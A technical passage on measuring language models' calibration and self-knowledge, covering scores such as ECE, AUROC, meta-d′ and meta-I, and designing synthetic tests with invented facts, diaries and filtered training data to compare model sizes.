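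A model's stated confidence must refer to the same event as the outcome it is scored against. In *Do Large Language Models Know What They Don't Know?*, Nel (2025) gave five large models 300 yes-or-no questions from a prediction market and asked for the probability of "yes". Only Claude Opus 4.5 had a positive skill score, 0.06, while GPT-5.2 scored −0.80. GPT-5.2 had apparently given its confidence in its own answer, so "no, 95%" was scored as a 95% chance of "yes". It gave a probability below 50% only once, and when it gave one above 90%, about 72% of its answers were right but only 34% of the events happened. This mix-up may largely explain its low score.

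### AUROC

AUROC compares every right answer with every wrong one:

AUROC = (pairs in which the right answer has higher confidence + half of the tied pairs) / all pairs

Suppose model C gives 100 answers. Of its 50 right answers, 45 have a confidence of 90% and 5 have 10%. Of its 50 wrong answers, 5 have 90% and 45 have 10%. Pairing each right answer with each wrong answer gives 2,500 pairs. The right answer has higher confidence in 45 × 45 = 2,025 of them, and 450 pairs are tied. Each tie counts as half, so AUROC is (2,025 + 225) / 2,500 = 0.90. For models A and B, every pair is tied, so AUROC is 0.5 at every size.

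| Model | Accuracy | ECE | Brier | Skill | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 25% | 0 | 0.1875 | 0 | 0.50 |
| B, small | 30% | 0.60 | 0.57 | −1.71 | 0.50 |
| B, medium | 60% | 0.30 | 0.33 | −0.38 | 0.50 |
| B, large | 88% | 0.02 | 0.106 | 0.00 | 0.50 |
| C | 50% | 0 | 0.09 | 0.64 | 0.90 |

How a score treats ties matters for small models, which often repeat the same stated confidence. The formula in *Let the Model Distribute Its Doubt* (2025) gives no credit for ties, so models A and B would score 0 instead of 0.5. A study that used this formula could report a sharp rise in discrimination when larger models had only begun to vary their stated confidence.

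### Why recalibration cannot change AUROC

Recalibration replaces each confidence with a corrected one, using a rule learned from questions with known answers. If the rule is strictly increasing, it preserves the order of the confidences, including any ties. AUROC is calculated by comparing confidences in pairs, and only their order matters, so it cannot change.

ECE can change a lot while AUROC stays the same, as an example from *How to measure metacognition* (Fleming and Lau, 2014) shows. Someone answers 60% of questions correctly and gives 90% confidence to every right answer and 80% to every wrong one. ECE is 0.38 and the skill score is −0.09, although AUROC is a perfect 1. Changing the confidence to 100% for right answers and 0% for wrong ones lowers ECE to 0 and raises the skill score to 1, but AUROC stays at 1.

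For model B, recalibration at each size would replace 90% with 30%, 60% or 88%. ECE would be 0 at every size, and the apparent emergence would disappear. AUROC would stay at 0.5, as it nearly did when Shen recalibrated Qwen2.5-0.5B. If a threshold in ECE disappears after recalibration, it reflects the confidence the model states rather than its ability to tell right answers from wrong ones. Recalibration must use different questions from the test, or ECE will look better than it is.

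Some common corrections are not strictly increasing functions of the confidence, so they can change AUROC. One kind merges neighboring confidences into a single value, which creates ties. Temperature scaling, which makes all of a model's option probabilities more or less extreme, can change the order of answers to different questions. Suppose a model gives its four options 0.70, 0.10, 0.10 and 0.10 on one question and 0.50, 0.50, 0 and 0 on another. A temperature of 2, which takes the square root of each probability and rescales the results to sum to 1, lowers the first question's top probability from 0.70 to 0.47 but leaves the second's at 0.50. The model is then more confident on the second question.

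### How bins and questions bias ECE

Measured ECE can be too low or too high, depending on the number of bins and questions. Wide bins can make it too low by hiding miscalibration. Suppose a model is right on 95% of the answers it gives with 85% confidence, and on 85% of the answers it gives with 95% confidence. If one bin holds equal numbers of both, its average confidence and accuracy are both 90%, so it shows no gap, although separate bins would each show a gap of 10 percentage points.

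Bins with few answers, by contrast, make ECE too high. Even if a model is perfectly calibrated, accuracy in a bin will differ from confidence by chance, and every difference adds to ECE. With n answers at confidence p, the average difference due to chance is about 0.8 × √(p(1 − p)/n). At 50% confidence, that is 0.08 for 25 answers and 0.04 for 100. For a perfectly calibrated model with confidences spread evenly between 0 and 1, ten bins give an average ECE of about 0.10 with 100 questions, 0.03 with 1,000 and 0.01 with 10,000.

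*Mitigating Bias in Calibration Error Estimation* (Roelofs, Cain and colleagues, 2020) measured this bias by simulating models whose true calibration was known. The bias was worst for perfectly calibrated models. With fewer than 500 questions, only miscalibration above 10% could be reliably detected, and detecting miscalibration of 2% took more than 10,000 questions. The paper used squared gaps, and most of its simulations copied the confidence patterns of image classifiers, so these figures are only a rough guide for language models.

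*A Ranking Approach for Measuring Calibration* (2026) shows that adding questions does not remove the bias if the number of bins grows just as fast. *Information-theoretic Generalization Analysis for Expected Calibration Error* (2024) derives a better rule, in which the number of bins grows with the cube root of the number of questions, so eight times as many questions would justify twice as many bins.

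ECE is especially sensitive to the choice of bins when a language model favors a few round numbers for its confidence. Dai and Wang recalculated ECE from the same replies to 1,000 MMLU questions, with confidence given from 0 to 100. Equal-width bins divide the confidence scale evenly, while equal-mass bins each hold about the same number of answers.

| Bins | GPT-5.2 | Llama-4-Maverick |
|---|---|---|
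| 10 of equal width | 0.082 | 0.115 |
| 15 of equal width | 0.095 | 0.132 |
| 20 of equal width | 0.102 | 0.145 |
| 10 of equal mass | 0.051 | 0.078 |

The number of bins has little effect on ECE when miscalibration is large. In *Beyond the Final Layer*, Llama-3's ECE outside English stayed between 0.228 and 0.233 as the number of bins rose from 10 to 25. The number of bins matters most when ECE is close to 0, as it would be for the larger models if calibration had emerged.

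The bias can differ between models even when they all get the same questions and bins. With 1,000 questions, a perfectly calibrated model that always states 90% puts all its answers in one bin and has an average ECE of about 0.01, compared with 0.03 for the model that uses the whole scale. A larger model that begins to use more of the scale could therefore look slightly worse calibrated only because its answers fall into more bins.

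Small samples also make ECE unstable. *The Confidence Trap* (2026) took 771 questions that an 8B model had answered and drew 100 random subsets at each of several sizes. ECE varied much more among subsets of 50 questions than among subsets of 500.

Roelofs and colleagues found that equal-mass bins gave less bias than equal-width bins. They also proposed adding equal-mass bins as long as accuracy keeps rising from each bin to the next, a method that *Human-Alignment, Calibration, and Activation Patterns in Large Language Model Uncertainty* (2026) applies to language models. If a model uses only a few confidence values, giving each value its own bin is simpler.

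A researcher can also estimate what ECE a perfectly calibrated model would get. A program keeps the model's real confidences, randomly marks each answer right with a probability equal to its confidence, and calculates ECE. It repeats this a thousand times. If the model's real ECE lies within the range of the simulated values, the test finds no clear miscalibration.

### Meta-d′: separating self-knowledge from skill at the task

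AUROC depends partly on how good a model is at the task, though not on the exact confidence values the model gives. Fleming and Lau explain this with a person who performs at chance on questions with two possible answers. The person's right answers are lucky guesses, so the person has no basis for telling them from errors. A small model that performed at chance would likewise have an AUROC of about 0.5, however well it used its information. If AUROC first rises at the size where accuracy first exceeds chance, the rise may be a by-product of getting better at the task.

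Meta-d′ adjusts for this. It comes from signal detection theory, which psychologists use to study how people distinguish a signal from noise. The theory first measures performance on the task itself. Suppose a model must say whether a sentence is positive or negative. Let H be the share of positive sentences it calls positive, and F the share of negative sentences it calls positive. Then:

d′ = z(H) − z(F)

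As before, z converts a share to a position on the normal curve, so d′ is about 2 if H is 84% and F is 16%.

Meta-d′ is the value of d′ that would best explain the model's confidence ratings if the model had used all its information when giving them. It has no simple formula. A program tries different values and keeps the one that makes the observed ratings most likely:

meta-d′ = the value of d that maximizes P(confidence ratings | d)

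M-ratio = meta-d′ / d′

An M-ratio of 1 means that confidence uses all the information behind the answers. At 0.7, 30% of it is lost.

The formula that Dai and Wang used for meta-d′ applies z to two rates: the share of right answers given with high confidence and the share of wrong answers given with high confidence. Fleming and Lau call the resulting quantity type 2 d′ and consider it unsound. It assumes that the evidence behind right answers and the evidence behind wrong answers follow normal distributions with equal variance, which is generally false.

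M-ratio's adjustment for skill at the task works fairly well in tests on people. In *A comprehensive assessment of current methods for measuring metacognition*, Rahnev (2025) examined 17 measures and found that all the traditional ones depended strongly on task performance, while M-ratio depended on it only weakly. However, dividing by d′ can give extreme values when d′ is close to 0, so M-ratio is unsuitable for the smallest models if they are barely above chance.

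### What the 2026 signal-detection studies found

Servajean and Servajean measured meta-d′ in three large models on tasks with two possible answers. The models judged whether a sentence was positive or negative, whether it came from speech or writing, and whether someone had deleted a "the" from it. They also rated their confidence from 1 to 5. Each model judged 20,000 sentences for the first task and 10,000 for each of the others.

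| Model | Task | d′ | M-ratio | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | Positive or negative | 3.24 | 0.86 | 0.87 |
| GPT-5 | Speech or writing | 2.31 | 0.87 | 0.73 |
| GPT-5 | Missing "the" | 2.84 | 0.83 | 0.77 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp | Positive or negative | 3.24 | 0.69 | 0.80 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp | Speech or writing | 2.52 | 0.65 | 0.63 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp | Missing "the" | 1.26 | 0.71 | 0.57 |
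| Mistral-Medium-2508 | Positive or negative | 3.27 | 0.90 | 0.85 |
| Mistral-Medium-2508 | Speech or writing | 2.30 | 0.77 | 0.67 |
| Mistral-Medium-2508 | Missing "the" | 1.24 | 0.69 | 0.55 |

DeepSeek's AUROC fell from 0.80 on the first task to 0.57 on the third, close to chance. Its M-ratio hardly changed, which suggests that it had much less information on the third task but used a similar share of it. GPT-5's AUROC also varied with the task while its M-ratio stayed level. Mistral's M-ratio did fall, so the adjustment does not remove every difference. The study compared tasks, not sizes, but a small model is in a similar position to a large one facing a harder task.

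ECE would have been little help here because ratings from 1 to 5 are not probabilities. A researcher would have to decide what accuracy each rating should mean, and ECE would depend on that decision. AUROC and meta-d′ require only the order of the ratings.

Most tests of factual knowledge use open questions, and meta-d′ is poorly suited to these. Cacioli (2026), in *Do LLMs Know What They Know?*, explains that d′ is calculated from choices between two fixed answers, which open questions don't offer. If a researcher uses "right" and "wrong" as the two alternatives instead, d′ and meta-d′ come from the same table of confidence and correctness, which forces their ratio close to 1.

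Cacioli instead measured how much confidence reduces uncertainty about whether an answer is right:

meta-I = I(correct; confidence) / H(correct)

Here H(correct) is the uncertainty, in bits, about whether an answer is right before anyone sees its confidence. I(correct; confidence) is how much of that uncertainty the confidence removes. Models A and B score 0. For model C, knowing the confidence reduces the uncertainty from 1 bit to 0.47, so meta-I is 0.53.

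The study tested four models with 7B to 9B parameters on 5,000 questions from TriviaQA and 3,000 from Natural Questions. Each model answered every question at seven temperatures, for a total of 224,000 answers. Confidence was the average log-probability of the answer's tokens. The table shows results at a temperature of 1. All columns except the last are for TriviaQA.

| Model | Accuracy | AUROC | Meta-I | Meta-I, Natural Questions |
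|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B, base | 48% | 0.85 | 0.30 | 0.15 |
| Mistral-7B, instruction-tuned | 56% | 0.79 | 0.21 | 0.09 |
| Llama-3-8B, instruction-tuned | 58% | 0.83 | 0.26 | 0.16 |
| Gemma-2-9B, instruction-tuned | 63% | 0.76 | 0.15 | 0.11 |

On TriviaQA, confidence was most informative for the least accurate of the four models and least informative for the most accurate. ECE alone could not show this, because recalibration could bring it close to 0 for all four without removing the differences in AUROC. These differences matter in practice, because when each model answered only the half of the questions it was most confident about, accuracy rose by 26 percentage points for the Llama-3 base model but by 17 for Gemma-2.

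Each model's meta-I also varied by subject. Science and technology had the lowest of the six subjects for every model, and Gemma-2 ranged from 0.08 there to 0.28 on popular culture. Benchmarks with different mixes of subjects may therefore give different AUROCs. Raising the temperature lowered accuracy in all four models but hardly changed meta-I in three of them.

Meta-I adjusts for overall accuracy, but in this study it ranked the models in the same order as AUROC on both sets of questions, so AUROC would have been enough to compare them. The study gives no ECE values, so it does not show how often ECE and AUROC disagree in practice.

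A marking error in an earlier version shows how such a comparison can be distorted. The marking program often rejected correct answers inside longer sentences, and it missed 53% of one model's correct answers but 26% of another's. After a correction, Mistral's accuracy rose from 43% to 56%, and its meta-I fell from first to third among the four models. Cacioli withdrew the claim that accuracy and informative confidence rank models in exactly opposite order. The July survey *Metacognition in LLMs* (2026) repeats a related claim from an early version, that AUROC and M-ratio rank models in opposite order. If larger models write longer answers, the same error could create a false threshold between sizes or hide a real one.

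### The smallest useful set of scores

A study that makes a claim about size should report at least accuracy, ECE, the Brier skill score and AUROC for every model. Accuracy shows whether ECE fell only because the model answered more questions correctly. AUROC shows whether confidence separates right answers from wrong ones. The skill score shows whether the model's confidences are more useful than giving its average accuracy as the confidence for every question, and it needs no bins. Alongside ECE, the study should give the number of questions, the type and number of bins, and the ECE that a perfectly calibrated model would get under the same conditions.

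Each score also needs a margin of error, and models of every size should answer the same questions so that differences in question difficulty don't look like differences between models. *Can LLMs Predict the Future?* (2026) compares two models' Brier scores only on questions that both answered, then recalculates the difference on 10,000 random resamples of those questions. The same resampling works for ECE, skill and AUROC.

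For tasks with two possible answers, d′ and M-ratio are worth adding for every model size that scores clearly above chance. If AUROC rises with size while M-ratio stays level, the larger models are better at the task but use the available information no more efficiently when judging their answers.

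## Building a synthetic test where what the model knows is known

The scores above treat all wrong answers alike, whether the training text never contained the fact or the model failed to retain or recall it. If a small model answers the rodeo question with "Texas", a researcher can seldom tell which happened. Training sets can contain trillions of tokens, many developers do not publish them, and a search for "rodeo hall of fame" would miss passages that state the fact in other words.

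The difference matters when comparing model sizes. When models are trained on the same text, the same facts are missing for all of them, but larger models usually retain more of what the text contains. Smaller models therefore make more errors on facts that were in the text. If these errors are easier or harder to detect than errors on missing facts, AUROC will change with size even if models get no better at detecting either kind.

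Using invented facts removes most of the doubt about what a model knows. A researcher who makes up people, writes their biographies and trains the model on the biographies knows which facts the model saw and how many times, but must still measure how many it retained.

### Generating the facts and setting their frequency

*Physics of Language Models* (2023) created a population of 100,000 invented people, which later studies have adapted. Each person has a unique full name and randomly chosen details such as a birth date and an employer. There are 67,200 possible birth dates and between 100 and 1,000 options for most other details, so a guess at any of these is right at most 1% of the time. *How do language models learn facts?* (2025) uses a similar population in which no fact follows from any other, so a model can only answer from memory. *Where Knowledge Collides* (2026) also replaces the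 names of birthplaces, companies and universities with random words, so a model cannot rely on what it already associates with a real university.

A smaller population is enough to show the whole procedure. Suppose a researcher invents 8,000 people, half from the north of an imaginary country and half from the south. Each person is a weaver, a potter, a smith or a baker. In the north, 70% of people are weavers and each of the other trades makes up 10%. In the south, each trade makes up 25%.

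The researcher writes 100 biographies of each person in varied wording, all of which give the person's name and region. For one group of 2,000 people, no biography mentions the person's trade, and these trades are the held-back facts. For three other groups of 2,000, the trade appears in 1, 10 or all 100 biographies. Every name appears equally often, so a model cannot identify the held-back facts from an unfamiliar name.

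### Computing the ideal confidence

The ideal confidence is what a reader with perfect memory would have after reading all the biographies. For a trade that appears at least once, it is 1. For a held-back trade, it depends on the region. The best answer for a northerner is "weaver" with a confidence of 0.70, and any answer for a southerner should have a confidence of 0.25.

Conflicting biographies would add more levels of ideal confidence. Suppose each statement of a southerner's trade is right 80% of the time and otherwise names one of the other three trades at random. The ideal confidence is 0.80 after one statement and 0.98 after two that agree. After two that disagree, it is 0.46 for each of the two trades named.

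Real models forget, so their confidence should also reflect what they have lost. The table shows a small model with invented retention rates, again using truthful biographies. When the model has not retained a person's trade, it guesses the most likely trade for the region.

| Biographies that give the trade | Trades retained | Accuracy, northerners | Accuracy, southerners |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 70% | 25% |
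| 1 | 10% | 73% | 32.5% |
| 10 | 60% | 88% | 70% |
| 100 | 95% | 98.5% | 96.3% |

In practice, the researcher measures accuracy and calculates retention from it. If a is accuracy and g is the share of guesses that are right, retention is (a − g) / (1 − g). For southerners whose trade appears ten times, that gives (0.70 − 0.25) / 0.75 = 0.60.

### Running the test

The researcher asks for each person's trade, reads the model's confidence and compares it with these values. A wrong answer must come from ignorance if the trade was held back, and from a failure to retain or recall it if the trade appeared 100 times. To tell whether the model failed to retain the trade or failed to recall it, the researcher can give it the start of a training sentence, such as "Orla Venn earned her living as a". If the model completes the sentence correctly but answers the question wrongly, it has stored the fact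 but not recalled it when asked.

Held-back facts give the cleanest comparison between sizes because no model of any size can exceed 25% accuracy on the held-back southerners except by luck. If average confidence on these questions falls from 0.90 in a small model to 0.25 in a large one, rising accuracy cannot explain the improvement, whereas it could explain the improvement in ECE in Shen's results. The researcher can also compare each confidence directly with 0.25, which avoids both bins and the sampling error in measured accuracy. Accuracy measured on 1,000 such people could easily differ from 25% by two or three percentage points by chance.

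Taught facts show whether a model's confidence separates what it has retained from what it guesses. For the 1,000 southerners whose trade appears ten times, two models might each retain 600 trades and guess the other 400, getting a quarter of the guesses right. One gives a confidence of 1 to the retained trades and 0.25 to the guesses, while the other gives 0.70 to every answer. Both are perfectly calibrated, but the first has an AUROC of 0.93 and the second has 0.50.

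### Facts that appear only once

Rare facts should have their own group. *Tracing the Scientific Discovery Capacity of LLMs to Their Training Data* (2026) defines the monofact rate as the number of facts that appear exactly once, divided by the total number of statements. If 200 facts appear once among 1,000 statements, the rate is 20%. The next statement from the same source then has about a 20% chance of containing a new fact, according to the Good–Turing estimate, a standard statistical method.

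*Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (2023) builds on this to show that a calibrated model that writes freely must give new facts about as much probability as the source does. Because the model cannot distinguish the true new statements from the many other possible ones, most of those it writes will be false. The result applies to arbitrary facts, such as a stranger's birthday, but not to facts that follow from a rule.

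A model can therefore make fewer false statements and be worse calibrated. In the simulations of *Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration* (2025), the rate of false statements rose roughly in line with the monofact rate. Giving extra weight to about 6% of the training examples halved false statements in some cases but worsened calibration. A model that answers questions can avoid this conflict by stating a low confidence or declining to answer, so a test should allow both. Models of every size should also be trained on the same facts at the same frequencies.

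### The diary experiment

Prato, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do Large Language Models Know How Much They Know?*, tested whether models can tell how much they have learned about an invented person. They gave each person a diary of one to eight entries. Each entry was a separate training document with a title, such as "Tom's Diary Entry 1", and one to eight lines, such as "Time: Morning" or "Mood: Happy". The researchers then asked the model to recall all of a person's entries in order.

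The datasets ranged from 1,000 to 64,000 diarists, doubling at each step, and the largest held 288,000 entries. Training included every entry, along with the question and full answer for 90% of the diarists. Prato and colleagues used half of the remaining questions to choose the best version of each model and the other half to test it. When they trained models on the diaries first and the questions afterwards, the models forgot the diaries, so they trained on both together. An answer counted as right only if it contained every entry, no extra ones and no mistakes, a rule that can make gradual progress look sudden.

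They compared three model families. OPT (7M to 2.7B parameters) and Pythia (70M to 2.8B) continue a text. Flan-T5 (80M to 3B) has one part that reads the question and another that writes the answer.

The size at which performance improved differed greatly between model families. The 7M OPT model did best with 4,000 diarists and got worse with more, which suggests that it had run out of capacity. The 125M OPT model kept improving up to 64,000 diarists, and on the largest datasets it did far better than the larger 160M Pythia model. Flan-T5 began to improve only at about 780M parameters, and only with the two largest datasets used at that size.

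Most errors were in the number of entries recalled. With 8,000 diarists, small OPT and Pythia models recalled a seemingly random number of entries, while larger ones usually recalled the right number. Flan-T5 recalled a random number at every size with 8,000 diarists but improved with size when there were 32,000. Neither longer diaries nor longer entries led to more errors.

As a control, Prato and colleagues merged each person's diary entries into a single training document. Every model did much better, and all the Flan-T5 models were almost perfect. So the Flan-T5 models could store the diaries and write them out, but they failed when they had to gather entries from separate documents and stop after the last one.

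Another comparison shows that parameter count alone did not set the threshold. With 32,000 diarists, Prato and colleagues trained one small model from each family twice, once starting from its pretrained weights and once from random ones.

| Model | Parameters | Accuracy, pretrained | Accuracy, random start |
|---|---|---|---|
| OPT | 125M | 91.9% | 82.2% |
| Pythia | 70M | 21.6% | 45.5% |
| Flan-T5 | 77M | 13.1% | 12.1% |

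Pythia did twice as well without pretraining as with it, at the same size. Prato and colleagues suspect that Flan-T5's architecture or training settings limited its performance. We can't tell from this comparison how much architecture matters, because the OPT model was also much larger than the other two.

Models trained on more diaries also trained on more worked answers, from 894 with the smallest dataset to 57,600 with the largest. A gain from a larger dataset may therefore come from more practice at listing entries. Fixing the number of worked answers while varying the number of diaries would separate the effect of practice from the effect of more diaries.

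### Whether the diary test measures calibration or recall

Prato and colleagues conclude that, given sufficient scale, all the model families they tested know how much they know. Their test measures recall but not confidence, so a model that recalls a random number of entries could still be perfectly calibrated.

Suppose a model has learned only that diaries of one to eight entries are equally common. After one entry, it should give a 1/8 chance that the diary ends there. After four entries the chance should be 1/5, and after eight it should be 1. A model that stopped with these probabilities would recall the right number of entries one time in eight, or 12.5%. Flan-T5's scores of 13.1% and 12.1% are close to what such a model would get if it made no other mistakes. The improvement in larger models shows that they retrieve more about each diarist, but not that their confidence is better calibrated.

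The same diaries could be used to test calibration. A researcher would feed the model a person's true entries one at a time and, after each one, read the probability it gives to the diary ending there. If the model is calibrated, diaries should end at 70% of the points where it gives a probability of 70%. AUROC would measure how reliably the real endings get higher probabilities than the other points.

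Recalling the right number could count as a narrow kind of self-knowledge, because the model has to recognize that it has nothing more to add. But the model had practiced this one task on thousands of other diarists. Prato and colleagues caution that the result may not extend to other topics, and that such repetitive training may harm a model's general language ability.

### Switching a fact on and off

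Liu, Jaakkola and colleagues (2024), in *Fictitious Synthetic Data Can Improve LLM Factuality via Prerequisite Learning*, stored invented facts in a small set of extra parameters that they could attach to Llama-3-8B or remove. They used a separate set of parameters to teach the model how to answer questions.

They made two attachments with conflicting facts about the same invented subjects. For example, Mira Telka was an astrophysicist in one and an architect in the other. With either one attached, the model gave the matching answer about 95% of the time. With neither, it matched the first version 16% of the time and the second 5%, about the same as a model that had never seen any invented facts.

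This design could solve a problem that Kadavath and colleagues faced with P(IK), where a model might have learned only which questions are hard for everyone. A researcher could ask one model the same question with and without the fact attached. The question would be just as hard for other models in both cases, so a difference in confidence would have to come from the attached fact.

Liu and colleagues also used exposure to teach the model to express doubt, controlling how familiar a fact was by changing how many paraphrases of it the model saw. In the main test, some versions of the training data left a fact out and answered the question about it with "I don't know." The researchers then tested the model on real questions and compared it with one that had learned to decline questions by training on real facts.

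| Response to real questions | Trained with invented facts | Trained with real facts |
|---|---|---|
| Right, when the model knew the answer | 54.9% | 53.2% |
| Declined, when the model knew the answer | 33.6% | 35.5% |
| Declined, when it did not know | 85.6% | 85.3% |

Training on invented facts therefore taught the model when to doubt its answers to real questions about as well as training on real facts did. The model still declined a third of the questions it could have answered. In a further test with a middle level of exposure, it learned to begin some answers with "I think it might be", and its replies to real questions were generally less certain when the subject's Wikipedia page was less popular. These results all come from an 8B model, so they can't show whether there is a threshold below that size.

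### Paired answers that expose ignorance

Questions with many acceptable answers need a different design. *Experts Don't Cheat* (Johnson, Tarlow and colleagues, 2024) illustrates the problem with a model that gives a coin a 50% chance of landing heads. The model may know that the coin is fair, or it may be unable to tell apart two biased coins, one favoring heads and one favoring tails. Its predictions are calibrated in both cases, but it lacks knowledge only in the second.

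Their solution is to train the model on pairs of independent answers to the same question and let it see one before it predicts the other. An expert gains nothing from looking at someone else's answer, whereas a model that lacks knowledge does. Suppose one biased coin lands heads 90% of the time and the other 10%. If the model can't tell which coin it has, it gives heads 0.50. After seeing one toss land heads, it should give a second head 0.82:

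P(heads, then heads) = (0.9² + 0.1²) / 2 = 0.41

P(heads after heads) = 0.41 / 0.50 = 0.82

For a coin the model knows is fair, the second probability remains 0.50. Johnson and colleagues divide the probability of an answer by its probability after the model has seen that answer once. The result is 1 for the fair coin and 0.50 / 0.82 = 0.61 for the unknown coin. They prove that if a model's predictions of pairs of answers are calibrated, one minus this ratio is an upper limit on how often the model gives answers that the true source would never give.

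The researchers tested the method on statements about the digits of π. A request for one digit had many true replies, such as "That's an even number" or a spelling of the digit. Early digits appeared more often in training than later ones, so the researchers knew where the model should be ignorant. The model had only 19M parameters and was trained from scratch. Its rate of false statements usually stayed within the limit. Ranking its answers by how close the ratio was to 1 filtered out false statements at least as well as using token probabilities or agreement among samples. Some ratios exceeded 1, which is impossible for a calibrated model, and a few malformed answers had ratios of 10,000 or more.

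A model with far fewer than 1B parameters can therefore provide a useful signal of what it doesn't know, at least on one narrow subject and after special training. Johnson and colleagues did not compare model sizes on this task. Their method also adds little when a question has only one right answer that can be worded only one way. Showing the model that answer would raise the answer's probability to 1, so the ratio would equal the model's original confidence.

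Ordinary calibration scores can miss the ignorance that paired answers reveal. In a separate test, Johnson and colleagues trained image classifiers to predict how people would label ambiguous pictures, then made the task harder. For a group of eight standard classifiers, ECE stayed at 0.03 and the group's estimate of the squared error of its probabilities stayed at 0.014, although that error rose from 0.053 to 0.148. On the harder task, the best model trained on pairs estimated its error at 0.153, and the true error was 0.150.

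### A larger model in place of the truth

For ordinary text, nobody knows the true probability of the next word. In *Distinguishing the Knowable from the Unknowable with Language Models*, Ahdritz, Qin and colleagues (2024) used a much larger model's predictions as a substitute for it. Many words could follow "Vänern is", but only one country should follow "Vänern is the largest lake in". When a small model is unsure of the next word, they treat its uncertainty as epistemic if the large model is almost certain, and as aleatoric if the large model is also unsure.

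They measured certainty by entropy. Suppose the small model gives Sweden 0.5, Finland 0.3 and Norway 0.2, an entropy of 1.49 bits. If the large model gives Sweden 0.99 and one other country 0.01, its entropy is only 0.08 bits.

Ahdritz and colleagues then trained a simple classifier on the small model's internal activity to predict whether the large model would be certain. For pairs such as LLaMA 7B and 65B, its AUROC was above 0.9. A classifier trained on Wikipedia articles still scored above 0.8 on other kinds of text, such as computer code. Because the two models tend to be unsure in the same places, the researchers also trained classifiers only on words where the small model was about equally unsure, so that they could not succeed by copying the small model's entropy.

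They also tried a method that needs no labels. It shows the small model a prompt followed by one possible next word, then repeats the prompt. A model that lacks knowledge should be more likely to repeat the word it was just shown, much as Johnson and colleagues' model gained from seeing another answer. This method also did better than chance.

The design's weakness for testing size is that the large model also has gaps in its knowledge. Where both models lack the relevant knowledge, the design counts the small model's gap as aleatoric uncertainty. This error grows as the two models approach the same size, and a 65B model compared with itself would appear to have no epistemic uncertainty. An invented population avoids this problem because its true answers do not depend on any model.

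### Evidence placed in the prompt

Putting the evidence in the prompt removes memory from the test. Cerda-Mardini, Chandar and Madathil (2026), in *Consistent but Miscalibrated*, gave nine models 100 estimates of the probability of an event, such as a flood. The researchers chose the distribution the estimates came from, so they knew its most likely value and how tightly the estimates clustered. The models then chose one of seven phrases for how likely the event was, from "exceptionally unlikely" to "virtually certain", and one of seven for how certain the prediction was.

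The study's calibration score runs from 0 to 1 and measures whether stronger phrases go with higher numbers, with a penalty for phrases that a model never uses. It depends mainly on order, so it resembles AUROC more than ECE. When the phrases described how likely an event was, GPT-5.4 scored 0.96, Qwen3-32B 0.78 and Qwen3-4B 0.70. Qwen3-4B thus came close to Qwen3-32B, which is eight times its size, while DeepSeek-R1-7B scored only 0.18. Cerda-Mardini and colleagues suggest that size alone may not produce calibration, but they caution that only one of their models had about 32B parameters.

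No model scored above 0.40 for how certain the prediction was. This may be partly because the test covered a narrow range of certainty. For events with a likelihood of about 45%, the estimates typically varied by about 7 percentage points in the least certain cases and by less than 2 in the most certain, so a model that called all of them "somewhat certain" would not be badly wrong. Scoring the phrases against the variance of the estimates instead raised GPT-5.4's score from 0.37 to 0.57.

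Scores did not improve when the prompt stated the most likely value and the degree of clustering. Cerda-Mardini and colleagues conclude that the models have trouble turning known numbers into suitable words. In a test that relied only on verbal confidence, this difficulty could look like a lack of calibration.

Englberger and Dhami (2026), in *Unveiling Causal Calibration*, studied whether models connect a stated probability with the same information in a table. For example, a text might say that 20% of long-term smokers develop lung cancer, while a table might list long-term smokers, 20% of whom developed it. They trained models on such tables and asked them for the probability directly. They also put both kinds of evidence in the prompt. Larger models seemed to store the two in a partly shared form, while smaller ones seemed less able to combine them. In the invented population, a small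 model might therefore learn to guess "weaver" for northerners but be unable to say that the guess has a 70% chance of being right. Comparing its token probabilities with its stated confidence would reveal this gap.

Researchers can hold back whole types of problem from training, as well as single facts. *Probabilistic Calibration Is a Trainable Capability in Language Models* (2026) trains models from 0.6B to 27B parameters to produce random values that follow a distribution given in the prompt. Some of the test distributions resemble the training ones, while others have a new shape, such as four separate peaks, which helps distinguish a general skill from success only on familiar shapes.

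### A model that saw only primary-school material

Filtering a model's entire training text creates a much larger range of topics that the model is known not to have learned. For *LittleLearner*, Li, Zeller and colleagues (2026) trained a 5B model from scratch on 88 billion tokens of text suited to American elementary schools, up to the fifth grade. They trained a second model of the same size on unfiltered text for comparison. The filtered model answered elementary science questions but did much worse on more advanced ones, while the comparison model did about equally well on both.

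Li and colleagues propose testing the model's self-knowledge with tasks inside, near and beyond what it has learned, but they did not run this test. They do give one suggestive example, in which the model replied that Schrödinger's cat, a thought experiment in physics, "is a cat with two faces", with no sign of doubt. This is weak evidence about calibration because it is a single reply and they did not measure the model's confidence.

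The models would suit a comparison of sizes, because Li and colleagues also trained versions with 0.6B and 1.3B parameters and tested all three sizes on mathematics problems. Larger models did better on elementary problems and somewhat better on those from grades 6 and 7, but accuracy on grade 8 problems was close to zero at every size. As with the held-back trades, accuracy on the grade 8 problems does not rise with size. If the 5B model were less confident about them than the 0.6B model, higher accuracy could not explain the difference.

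The boundary is less exact than in an invented population. Some problems from grades 6 and 7 require only elementary arithmetic, so school grade is not an exact measure of what a model can work out. The filter also let through 149 of 6,000 more advanced passages from an outside collection, though only three of these contained advanced ideas.

### What goes wrong and how it shows

Most faults in a synthetic test leave a sign that a researcher can check for before comparing sizes.

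| Fault | How it shows | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Answers are easy to guess, or invented people resemble real ones | A model that never saw the biographies scores above the expected chance level | Screen the names and use that model's score as the chance level |
| The model memorizes one wording | It completes training sentences but fails the questions | Write each fact in many ways |
| Held-back people have unfamiliar names | Confidence is low for new names but high for missing facts about familiar people | Mention everyone equally often |
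| Held-back facts leak into training | Accuracy on them rises above chance | Search the training text for them |
| Practice questions concern facts the model has not learned | Confidence on held-back facts rises after practice | Practice only on facts the model can already complete |
| New training damages old abilities | Performance on ordinary text or real questions falls | Mix ordinary text into the training |
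| Small models retain fewer facts | Accuracy on taught facts differs between sizes | Compare groups of facts with similar retention |

Chance levels can be higher than researchers expect. In Liu and colleagues' test of conflicting facts, a model that had seen no invented facts matched one set of answers 15% of the time. A researcher who assumed guessing would almost never succeed would have counted those matches as knowledge.

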